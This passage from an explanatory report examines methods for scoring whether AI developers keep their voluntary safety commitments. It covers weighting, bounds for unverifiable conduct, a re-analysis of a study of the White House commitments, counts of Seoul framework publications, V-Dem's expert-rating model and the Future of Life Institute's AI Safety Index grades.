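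### Whether longer lists go with lower scores

The database can be used to test whether actors that promise more keep less of what they promise. The number of rules in a constitution correlates with compliance at 0.15 under the half-point rule and 0.11 under the ratio. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt report that neither correlation is significant and conclude that making many promises doesn't in itself appear to harm compliance. Even the larger correlation would account for only about 2% of the variation in compliance.

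This doesn't necessarily contradict what Chilton and Versteeg found about long lists of rights, although it sounds like the opposite. Their lists were far longer, and a database of 14 mostly traditional rules provides little evidence about lists of that length. They also measured respect for human rights in general, whether or not the constitution promised them. Similarly, an AI developer with a long list of promises could keep the usual share of the basic ones and still be more dangerous than its rivals.

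The trend also depends on the measure. The database shows compliance rising over the long run, mostly around the end of the Cold War in 1990, while Mataic and Finke found that gaps between promise and practice in religious freedom were becoming larger and more frequent. Both can be right, because the database records whether religious freedom meets a single threshold, whereas Mataic and Finke counted many restrictions, and a government can add several restrictions without falling below that threshold.

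### Which promises should count most

The formulas so far give every promise equal weight. An evaluator can instead assign each promise its own weight. The weighted ratio is the total weight of the promises a firm keeps divided by the total weight of all its promises.

Weighting the promises can change the ratio substantially. Suppose the four promises that Firm A breaks are about dangerous capabilities and count three times as much as the six it keeps. Its ratio drops from 0.60 to 6/18, or 0.33. If the six kept promises count triple instead, the ratio rises to 18/22, or 0.82.

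If every promise gets equal weight, nobody can accuse the evaluator of choosing weights to hurt a particular firm. Equal weights aren't neutral, though, because how much an item counts depends on how finely the coder divides it. The item on staff reports in Anthropic's policy contains at least seven promises, so it would count at least seven times as much as an item with one. Averaging within each topic before averaging across topics limits this problem but creates a smaller one, because a promise then counts for less in a topic with more promises. With equal weights inside its groups, the constitutional database would give a rule in a group of three a twelfth of the total weight and a rule in a group of four a sixteenth.

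Experts can supply weights instead. In *Which Constitutional Provisions Are Most Important?* (Albert, Barak-Corren and colleagues, 2024), the 12 authors, all specialists in constitutions, separately rated 340 kinds of provision from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important). Four tied for first with an average of 4.75: the amendment procedure, secret ballots, a commission to oversee elections and the structure of the executive. Provisions on elections averaged 4.02, compared with 2.54 for principles and symbols such as the flag.

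Rights were rated lower than the attention they get might suggest. The highest-rated right, freedom of assembly, ranked only 15th. Rights make up 118 of the 340 provisions, so they would account for 35% of an equally weighted index.

Term limits outranked a ban on torture largely because Albert and colleagues asked how much a choice on each topic would affect the nature of a country's government. If they had asked how much harm a violation does to its victims, the order might well have been reversed. AI specialists would face the same ambiguity. A promise to report to the board shapes how a company is run, while a promise to test for biological weapons risks is about the damage that a breach might allow. Anyone who asks experts for weights has to tell them which kind of importance to rate.

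The 12 scholars agreed closely on some provisions and hardly at all on others. Nine rated secret ballots very important and the other three somewhat important. For provisions that favour particular political parties, five chose "very important" and two "very unimportant". Some scholars used the whole scale, while others rated most provisions important. In a simple average, those who used more of the scale have more influence on the ranking. Asking each expert to divide 100 points among the promises would reduce that effect.

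Importance ratings also depended on context. About 26% of provisions averaged 4 or more for countries in general, compared with about 34% for new democracies. Albert and colleagues acknowledge that they have similar backgrounds and might be "collectively completely wrong". A panel of AI safety researchers would also have similar backgrounds, and many would have worked for the firms in question.

Factor analysis sets weights without asking anyone's opinion, but the weights don't measure how important each promise is. It gives a high weight to promises whose fulfilment tends to go along with the fulfilment of others. A crucial safeguard that varies independently of the others would get little weight. So would a promise that every firm keeps, because an indicator that never varies can't correlate with anything. The method also needs far more cases than a dozen developers, such as the thousands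 of country-years available in studies of states. With so few developers, adding one more could change the weights used to score all of them.

Equal weights within and across topics are probably the most defensible choice for AI developers, with a second calculation using expert weights to see whether the results change. If Firm A's ratio ranges from 0.33 to 0.82 depending on the weights, readers should know that. They should also see the score for every promise, so that someone who cares only about cybersecurity can ignore the rest.

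### Bounds for unknown conduct

The evaluator in the three-firm example knew everything, but in practice many promises are graded "no evidence found". The evaluator can't use any formula to work out what happened in those cases.

Suppose that Firm A still keeps six of its ten promises, but outsiders can establish only that it kept four and broke one, leaving five unknown. An evaluator who ignored the unknowns would report 4/5, or 80%, well above the true 60%. The estimate is too high because three of the four broken promises were among those that outsiders couldn't check.

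A safer method is to calculate the score twice. Counting all the unknown promises as broken gives the lowest possible share kept, 4/10 or 40%, and counting them all as kept gives the highest, 9/10 or 90%. If X is the number of unknowns and K now counts only promises the evaluator can confirm the firm kept, the bounds are K/P and (K + X)/P. The true share lies between them if the evaluator got the known promises right.

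The same method works for the half-point average. Firm A has four items it never promised, worth two points in total, so its bounds are (4 + 2)/14 and (9 + 2)/14, or 0.43 and 0.79. Giving each unknown promise 0.5 and reporting the result, 0.61, as Firm A's score would be a mistake. Under the half-point rule, 0.5 already means that the firm made no promise, so readers could not tell a missing promise from hidden conduct.

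Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds involve no probabilities. The true value could be anywhere in the range, and the middle is no more likely than the ends. An evaluator with good reason to think that a firm keeps most of its unseen promises can also report a narrower range, as long as they state the assumption next to it.

### Four figures to publish for AI developers

Instead of a single score, an evaluator could publish four figures for each developer.

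| Figure | Calculation | Main source of uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth of promise | P/n | Sentences that coders can't agree are promises |
| Share kept | K/P | Promises with no evidence either way |
| Unpromised good conduct | U/(n − P) | Practices that a firm may follow without disclosing them |
| Share unverifiable | X/P | Evidence that comes only from the firm |

For the share of promises kept and the share that can't be verified, P excludes promises graded "not applicable". Both shares should cover every other promise the firm made, including those that aren't on a common list. Measuring breadth and unpromised conduct requires a common list so that firms can be compared.

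An outsider with incomplete evidence might see the three firms as follows. Firm A's promises are as above, and the outsider knows that it doesn't do two of the four things it never promised. For Firm B, the outsider can confirm one of its two promises and three of its unpromised practices, and can rule out four others. For Firm C, the outsider can confirm four practices and rule out five.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
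| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth of promise | 71% | 14% | 0% |
| Share kept | 40–90% | 50–100% | No promises |
| Unpromised good conduct | 0–50% | 25–67% | 29–64% |
| Share unverifiable | 50% | 50% | No promises |

Firm B keeps all its promises and Firm A keeps 60%, but their ranges overlap, so the outsider can't say which is more reliable. An evaluator should rank one firm above another only when the first firm's lower bound is higher than the second's upper bound. Firm B's range is wide for a different reason from Firm A's. It made only two promises, so one missing fact moves its score by 50 percentage points.

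The upper and lower bounds on the share of promises kept always differ by the share that can't be verified. Publishing that share separately is still useful, because readers often remember the middle of a range and forget its width. The separate figure makes it obvious when most of a firm's record is unknown.

Breadth and the share unverifiable can also have ranges. If coders doubt whether two of Firm A's ten promises are really promises, its breadth is between 57% and 71%. If one of those two is the only promise Firm A is known to have broken, the upper bound on its share kept also rises, from 90% to 100%.

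The main question in calculating the share unverifiable is whether to believe the firm. If two of Firm A's four confirmed promises rest only on its own statements, a stricter evaluator would move them to the unknown column. That would raise the share unverifiable to 70% and reduce the lower bound for the share kept to 20%.

High breadth is the figure readers are most likely to mistake for a virtue. Chilton and Versteeg surveyed more than 4,000 Chileans shortly before a referendum on a draft constitution with one of the world's longest lists of rights. Respondents tended to think that more rights were better and saw no trade-off between the number of rights and how well a government would protect them, although most planned to vote against the draft.

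A low count isn't always a fault. When Albert and colleagues counted how many of 87 important provisions each constitution contained, New Zealand's had the fewest, with 36, and those of Armenia and the Republic of Congo had the most, with 77. Many of the provisions are substitutes for one another, so a country whose supreme court reviews laws doesn't need six provisions about a separate constitutional court. Similarly, a developer that commits to a thorough outside audit may have less need to promise several kinds of internal review.

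More evidence narrows the ranges without changing the formulas. If an auditor with inside access examined three of Firm A's five unknown promises and found one kept and two broken, the share kept would go from 40–90% to 50–70%. Firm A's upper bound would fall, so an evaluator who ranked firms by their best possible score would be penalising it for letting the auditor in.

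## What company disclosures show about promises kept

Few AI developers let auditors in, so comparisons of many companies must rely mainly on what the companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, using only evidence they had released by the end of 2024. OpenAI earned 83% of the possible points and Apple 13%, and the average was about 53%.

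The 53% is a better estimate of the share of promises that an outsider could confirm from AI companies' own documents than of the share the companies kept. Even as an estimate of what an outsider could confirm, it needs some correction.

### Thirty questions from eight commitments

The White House document is three pages long and sets no test for whether a company has done enough. Wang and colleagues therefore split its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

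| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking of AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

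The researchers collected each company's main documents, such as model cards, technical reports and safety policies. They then ran an automated web search for each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and checked every result by hand. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside tests. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1. Two researchers independently scored every item, citing a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

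A company earned a point only if its documents demonstrated the practice. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because its documents didn't show that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. OpenAI got no point for empowering its trust and safety team, because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but didn't mention such a team. All 16 companies earned the point for describing what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

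The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Apple, which signed in July 2024, scored lowest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies.

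These two patterns are nearly the same. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7%, below the September average. Knowing that a company signed early therefore adds little once we know whether it is a member. The researchers also accepted membership itself as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information, which raised members' scores directly. Removing those two indicators narrows the gap between members and non-members only from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of the gap has another cause. The members include some of the largest developers, which may behave better or may simply have more staff to write about what they do.

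Companies earned some of the points for conduct that came before the promise. Meta's points for work on climate change and for AI education rest on announcements from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on its role in a task force announced in 2019. These points aren't necessarily mistakes, because a company can keep a promise by continuing what it already did. But a high score isn't evidence that the commitments changed what companies do.

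### How well the scorers agreed

The two scorers gave the same initial answer on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic for two coders, corrects such figures for chance, much as Krippendorff's alpha does:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each scorer awarded points on 53.3% of items, the final rate, then by chance both would award a point on 0.533 × 0.533 = 28.4% of items and both would withhold it on 0.467 × 0.467 = 21.8%. Chance agreement would be 50.2%, and kappa would be (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51. Researchers usually call that moderate agreement and reserve "substantial" for values above 0.6.

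The estimate depends on how often each scorer initially awarded points, which the paper doesn't report. If each did so on 70% of items, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa about 0.42.

The two scorers disagreed on 117 items, or about seven of the 30 for each company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft finished with 25, 24, 23 and 22 points, so another pair of scorers could easily have ranked those four differently. Discussion among the whole team probably improved the final scores, but we can't tell by how much unless a second team repeats the scoring. The gap of 70 percentage points between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to be explained by scoring differences.

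The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. They wrote more specific criteria as they went along, in response to items they had disagreed on. This is a natural way to develop new criteria, but it means they already knew a good deal about the companies when they finalized them.

The criteria also allowed uneven scoring. Cohere restricts sensitive tools to employees whose role requires them, but it got no point for limiting access to model weights because its documents didn't mention weights. Google got the point, although the published reason, that it limits access to people who need it for business purposes, doesn't mention weights either.

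### Points for promises that didn't apply

The paper gives two averages for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. The 22.9% figure is impossible given the scores reported in the body, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none scored above two points out of three. The other five companies could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%.

The detailed scores show that the conflict comes from how Palantir was counted. Wang and colleagues gave Palantir, which mostly sells data analysis software, all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models. The total is 11 of 48 (22.9%) with those points and 8 of 48 (17%) without them. The text also lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero, which fits only the lower figure. It is best to leave Palantir out, which gives 8 of 45 (18%).

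Palantir's overall score has the same problem: it is 36.7% in the text and 46.7% in the grid of individual scores. Scale AI also has one more point in the grid than in the text, for sharing information with other companies, although the appendix explains why it didn't earn that point. The 53.3% average comes from the grid, while the company scores listed in the text average 52.5%. The abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%. These differences don't change the general picture, but they are a good reason to publish every score, as the researchers did, because nobody could have found the cause of the conflict from the averages alone.

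Watermarking is a much larger case of companies getting credit for a promise that didn't apply to them. It has the highest average score of the eight commitments, 92.2%, and 14 of the 16 companies got full marks. But eight companies, including Anthropic and IBM, got all four points by default because their flagship models don't generate audio or images. Amazon got one point by default because its flagship doesn't generate audio. These default points make up 33 of the 59 awarded for watermarking.

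The researchers describe these points as vacuous and give an average of 83.9% for the companies that did make such models, but they left the points in the overall scores. The table below excludes the watermarking points and Palantir's three points for model weights, and reduces the number of available points to match.

| Company | Score in the grid | Score without inapplicable items |
| --- | --- | --- |
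| OpenAI | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| Google | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% | 46.2% |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| Salesforce | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| Palantir | 46.7% | 30.4% |
| Cohere | 43.3% | 34.6% |
| Scale AI | 40.0% | 30.8% |
| Adobe | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Inflection | 36.7% | 26.9% |
| Stability AI | 36.7% | 36.7% |
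| Apple | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Average | 53.3% | 48.9% |

Removing only the watermarking points would bring the average down to 49.4%, but the effect on individual companies can be much larger. Anthropic's lead over Google would almost disappear. Inflection had tied with Adobe and Stability AI, but about a third of its points came from a promise about products it didn't make. Stability AI does make image models, and it earned three of its four watermarking points for actions it had taken.

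Another coding decision lowered some companies' scores. Under the White House text, companies should either set up rewards for people who find flaws in their AI systems or add those systems to an existing reward programme. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so Google, which had added generative AI to its existing programme, got half marks for a promise it had kept as written. If either action is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept this commitment, and the average score for it rises from 34% to 50%.

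The commitments also probably did not all cover the models the researchers examined. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. The study's flagship for Microsoft was Phi-4, a small model that may not have met that condition. Companies that signed in September made the same promises about any model more powerful than their own previous best. Applying the wording strictly might have left very little to score for some companies.

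### What a missing point means

A company could miss a point because its documents fell short of the criterion or because the researchers found no relevant documents. A missing point may therefore mean that the company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing the evidence.

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their models, so a missing document is evidence of a breach only for that commitment's seven indicators. The companies missed 224 points in total, 40 of them for public reporting. Counting those 40 as broken promises and the other 184 as unknown gives bounds on the share of promises kept.

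| | Lowest possible share kept | Highest possible share kept | Share unverifiable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 93% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 77% | 100% | 23% |
| Apple | 13% | 80% | 67% |
| All 16 companies together | 50% | 91% | 41% |

These figures exclude the inapplicable items and assume the remaining scores are correct. Together, the companies may have kept anywhere from half to nine-tenths of their promises. The evidence is strong enough to rank only two of the 120 possible pairs of companies. OpenAI did better than Apple and, by less than a percentage point, better than Palantir.

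The ranges are somewhat too wide, because a few missing points reflect evidence that a company lacks a practice, not just a lack of disclosure. For example, the researchers found that Apple's reward programme for security flaws didn't cover AI systems. Such programmes can't work unless outsiders know about them, so a company's silence about one is usually much stronger evidence that it doesn't exist than silence about an insider-threat programme.

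Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing any evidence, and that describing how they guard model weights could make the weights easier to steal. They still think it fair to score public evidence, because the promises were public and high-profile and the companies have spoken in favour of transparency. Scoring a company on its own publications also leaves it in control of its score. Every point for model-weight security went to at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

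These are good reasons to expect companies to publish more, but a company's silence still isn't evidence that it broke a promise. Letting companies control their scores is also a drawback, because a company can raise its score by writing about a practice it already has, and a breach that a journalist uncovers can't lower the score. The researchers credited helpful steps even when a company also did something that undermined those steps. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

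Asking the companies directly produced similar results. *MIT Technology Review* wrote to the first seven signatories in 2024, and six replied. Wang and colleagues' summary of the results describes evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less evidence of it on sharing information, rewarding outsiders and public reporting. The two exercises aren't independent, since both depend on what companies chose to disclose.

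Companies can be generous when they report on their own promises. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. They prefer Anthropic's web page, which lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. They also recommend that future pledges require such a report, perhaps six months after signing, and that governments tailor the promises to each company's work, so that a firm that doesn't develop models isn't asked for a promise about model weights that it would keep automatically.

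The scores are also old. They cover models such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and end a year before SB 53 made some of this reporting mandatory in California.

### Seoul, where a missing document is a breach

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul are easier to score from public evidence because companies promised to publish a safety framework by a deadline. A company that published none by then broke its promise, whatever it was doing in private.

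METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, had 12 entries in December 2025. Ten came from the 16 original signatories of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a publication rate of 63%. The six signatories without an entry were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two entries came from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the 16, so counting them would wrongly raise the rate to 75%. The government added more signatories to the commitments page in February 2025, days before the deadline.

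The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test, which was whether companies had met every component of the promise on time. In February 2025, just after the deadline, it announced that most of the 16 companies had not, and it named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them. Meta and xAI both appear on METR's list, which requires only that a company has published a framework at some point.

The all-or-nothing rule suits a watchdog, since a company that makes several promises is committed to all of them. But the rule gives Mistral AI, which had no framework on METR's list ten months later, the same result as Meta, which had one.

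Neither count measures whether the frameworks were any good or whether the companies followed them afterwards. SaferAI gave most of the frameworks low grades.

### Nearly 3,000 companies that mostly use AI

The studies so far cover a few well-known developers. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, from banks to mining firms. Most use AI but do not develop advanced models. The selection favoured large companies and sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights. About 60% of the sample was meant to come from developed markets.

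A language model used each company's annual reports, policies and web pages to fill in a survey based on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Its instructions were to record a practice only where the text clearly stated it, and to put anything that required interpretation in a separate field. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could review and add to their entries. Incomplete or ambiguous disclosures were labelled "insufficient information", which is more careful than scoring them as zero. But the method section gives no error rate for the language model, which would tend to miss loosely described practices under such strict instructions.

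| What the company publicly reports | Share of companies |
| --- | --- |
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for governing AI | 31% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| An ability to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Policies to limit harm to workers from AI | 14% |
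| A policy of human oversight for AI systems | 12.4% |
| A human rights impact assessment | 7% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

The shares fall steadily from statements of intent to the means of carrying them out, as we would expect if decoupling were common. But companies also have more reason to tell investors about a strategy than about an internal register. Large companies reported more of nearly everything. They may govern AI better, but they also publish longer reports. For example, 46.5% of the largest companies reported dedicated resources for governing AI, compared with 22% of the smallest.

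Published figures differ on the share of companies that publicly commit to a recognised AI governance framework. The UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, a launch notice, and Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* both give 10%, while the full report gives 13%. In the full report, 43.7% of companies have an AI strategy, and about 27% of those follow a framework. Companies with both therefore make up about 12% of the sample, and the total can't be lower than that, which rules out 10% but not 13%. The report also gives the total as 28.7% in one place, probably by mistake, because that number appears elsewhere as the answer to a different question.

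Even the 13% includes promises that aren't voluntary. Just over half of these companies cite the EU's AI Act, and any that are covered by the Act are promising only to do what the law already requires. Nearly half of the companies that cite the Act are based outside the EU, though many may still be covered if they sell there.

A company with an AI strategy has not necessarily promised to assess how its AI affects human rights, since the strategy may be a plan to cut costs. The difference between the 43.7% of companies with a strategy and the 7% that report human rights assessments therefore doesn't measure how many broke a promise. An earlier round of the project, with 1,000 companies, came a little closer to recording promises. Thomson Reuters reported that 71% of the companies with an AI strategy in that round included principles such as being ethical, safe or trustworthy, but those words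 are too vague to match with a particular practice.

Of the 836 companies that reported any AI impact assessment, only 28.7% also reported a human oversight policy. An assessment can identify where a system might cause harm, but someone then needs the authority to intervene. Reporting an assessment without an oversight policy is therefore a weakness in a company's disclosure, even if the company never promised to do both.

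The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 72% of companies in their study don't report conducting any AI impact assessments. They write that a lack of public disclosure "does not confirm inaction", but a Thomson Reuters article about the study states that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments". If the other 28% described themselves accurately, at least that many companies conduct assessments. The true share could be much higher, but the study provides no way to estimate it.

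## Asking experts to rate compliance

When a company publishes nothing about a practice, an evaluator can ask people who know the company. Experts are most useful when conduct is hidden, evidence is scattered across many sources, or checking a promise requires judgement.

V-Dem is the democracy project that supplied the constitutional database with its ratings of conduct. It points out that anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate a corrupt executive, but it takes an expert to assess how far the legislature does so in practice. Similarly, a research assistant can check whether Anthropic published a risk report on time, but deciding whether a new model's risks "significantly" exceed those of earlier models takes someone who knows the field.

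Experts still need access to information about what the developer did, though. A professor who has read the same system card as the coder knows no more than the coder about whether the developer skipped a test.

### How V-Dem collects its ratings

*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 experts have contributed to V-Dem, which covers 182 countries. About five experts independently rate each country in each year, and most experts rate only one country.

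V-Dem asks experts about specific matters because they are better at judging those than at judging "democracy". One question concerns political killings, which many governments try to conceal. The expert picks one of five ordered answers, from 0 to 4. A 0 means killings are systematic and top leaders typically incite or approve them; a 2 means killings happen occasionally, typically without such approval; and a 4 means there are none.

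Even with these descriptions, one expert's "somewhat respected" may be another's "mostly respected". If Norwegian experts were stricter than Brazilian ones, Norway would look worse than it should. V-Dem has three ways to detect such differences. In *bridge coding*, an expert also rates a second country over the same period, preferably one with a very different history, so that the expert uses more of the scale. In *lateral coding*, an expert rates many countries, so V-Dem can compare that expert's ratings with those of many others.

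The third way is the *anchoring vignette*, an invented case that contains all the facts needed to answer the question. Experts on any country can rate the same vignette. Since they all have the same information, differences in their ratings mostly reflect how they understand the scale.

### The model behind the scores

A simple average of the five ratings would mix up the country's conduct with the experts' rating habits. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with an *item response model*, a technique also used in educational testing.

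Let z be the true value of the latent trait, such as freedom from political killings, in one country and year. An expert doesn't see z but perceives it with an error, e:

perceived value = z + e

The typical size of an expert's errors is σ, which is small for a reliable expert and large for an unreliable one. Each expert also has personal cut-points, τ₁, τ₂ and so on, which divide the scale into answers. The expert gives the lowest answer if the perceived value is at or below τ₁, the next if it lies between τ₁ and τ₂, and so on. The probability of an answer between two neighbouring cut-points is therefore

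F((upper cut-point − z)/σ) − F((lower cut-point − z)/σ)

where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, usually the normal curve.

Suppose two people rate how fully AI developers ran the safety tests they promised, from 0 (hardly at all) to 3 (fully). The strict rater's cut-points are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the lenient rater's are −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. For now, neither makes errors.

| Case | True value (z) | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
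| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Test case with good conduct | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test case with poor conduct | −1 | 0 | 1 |

An evaluator couldn't tell from the grades for Firm X alone whether the raters had different standards or different information. The test cases suggest different standards, because the raters had identical facts and still differed by one grade each time. If they had agreed on the test cases, the evaluator would have needed to ask what each of them knew about Firm X.

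The correction matters more when the raters cover different firms. If the strict rater gives Firm Y a 2 and the lenient rater gives Firm W a 2, Firm Y did better despite the equal scores. A 2 from the strict rater means a true value between 0.5 and 1.5, while a 2 from the lenient rater means one between −0.5 and 0.5.

If the raters can make errors and the strict rater's σ is 0.5, the probability that this rater gives Firm X a 1 is 68%. If σ is 2, the probability falls to 20%, and the most likely answer becomes 0. The model gives less weight to a rater with a larger σ. If we could observe perceptions directly, the best estimate would weight each by 1/σ², so a rater with a σ of 0.5 would count 16 times as much as a rater with a σ of 2.

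Nobody knows z, the cut-points or σ in advance, so V-Dem estimates them together from all the ratings. It publishes each score with a range that has a 68% probability of containing the true value.

The model estimates each expert's reliability from how well they agree with the others, which could be a serious problem when the experts are rating AI companies. Suppose four outsiders have read a reassuring system card, and a fifth rater, an employee, knows that the company skipped a test. The employee will disagree with the majority, and if this happens often, the model will give the best-informed rater the lowest reliability score. An evaluator should therefore estimate scores for insiders and outsiders separately before combining them.

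An error in one year of V-Dem's ratings also tends to recur in the next, because experts often judge a whole period at once and the rating software lets them apply one answer to many years. Pemstein and colleagues tried models that tied each year's score to those of neighbouring years. They decided against this approach because Germany's good postwar record raised its scores for the Holocaust years, which every rater had put in the lowest category. The approach would be just as unsuitable for a developer that suddenly rewrote its safety policy.

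### When experts answer different questions

Adjusting cut-points works only if the experts are judging the same thing. V-Dem's question on how far a country's leaders respect the constitution seems to measure constitutional compliance directly, and the answers correlate fairly well with the constitutional database's scores.

That database's builders still advise caution, because nobody knows what criteria the experts use. One expert may rely on a personal reading of the text, while another counts only the violations that national courts have found. V-Dem also has scores for countries that weren't yet independent and had no national constitution, such as Algeria before 1962 and Angola before 1975. The experts can't have been rating respect for a national constitution in those cases.

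China has also scored above the United States on this question. The ranking may be accurate, since a constitution that promises little is easy to respect. It could equally mean that experts on the United States hold their government to a higher standard, or that some experts were rating general political stability. Without stated criteria, we can't tell which explanation is right. A question such as "Does OpenAI respect its safety framework?" would have the same problem.

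### The AI Safety Index

The best-known panel rating of AI companies comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. FLI's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July, is the fourth edition and covers nine companies.

FLI's staff first assembled an evidence pack with material dated up to 3 June 2026. For each of 37 indicators, it covered what each company had published, what journalists and outside researchers had reported, and how the company had answered a survey. Five of the nine companies replied to the survey. The staff also summarised relevant laws in China, the EU and several US states, so that reviewers wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by Western disclosure practices.

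Seven volunteers then graded the companies. They were the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, the governance scholar Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their field, using written A-to-F scales, and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

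| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Other five companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F to D- |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- | F to C- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- | F to D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ | F to D- |
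| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D- to D |

The number of companies and indicators has changed with every edition. *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies with 42 indicators, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) covered seven with 34, and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covered eight with 35. The table gives overall grades and scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, for three of the four editions.

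| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
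| DeepSeek | Not rated | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F (0.33) |

Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped by 0.03 points and crossed a grade boundary, and one passage of the July report still gives the company a C+. Trager was new to the panel in that edition. If six reviewers averaged 2.31 and a new reviewer graded a full letter lower, the average would fall to 2.17 with no change in the company's conduct. FLI had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and reviewers may have expected more than before.

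The ranking of companies within an edition is more reliable than their letter grades, because a strict reviewer who grades every company lowers all the grades. But FLI keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no ranges, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. V-Dem releases a dataset with its individual experts' ratings. FLI could do something similar by giving each reviewer a code number, although with seven named reviewers, some readers might guess who gave which grade.

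### What the grades say about promises

The index mainly rates how responsibly companies behave. In the risk assessment domain, FLI tells reviewers to focus on what companies have done rather than what they have promised. A company can therefore get an F without breaking any commitment.

Grades for safety frameworks show how far quality and compliance can diverge. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its unconditional promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause. Axios led with this finding in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- between the two latest editions. The panel judged its framework the most detailed of the nine companies' and evidently gave that detail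 more weight than the retreat.

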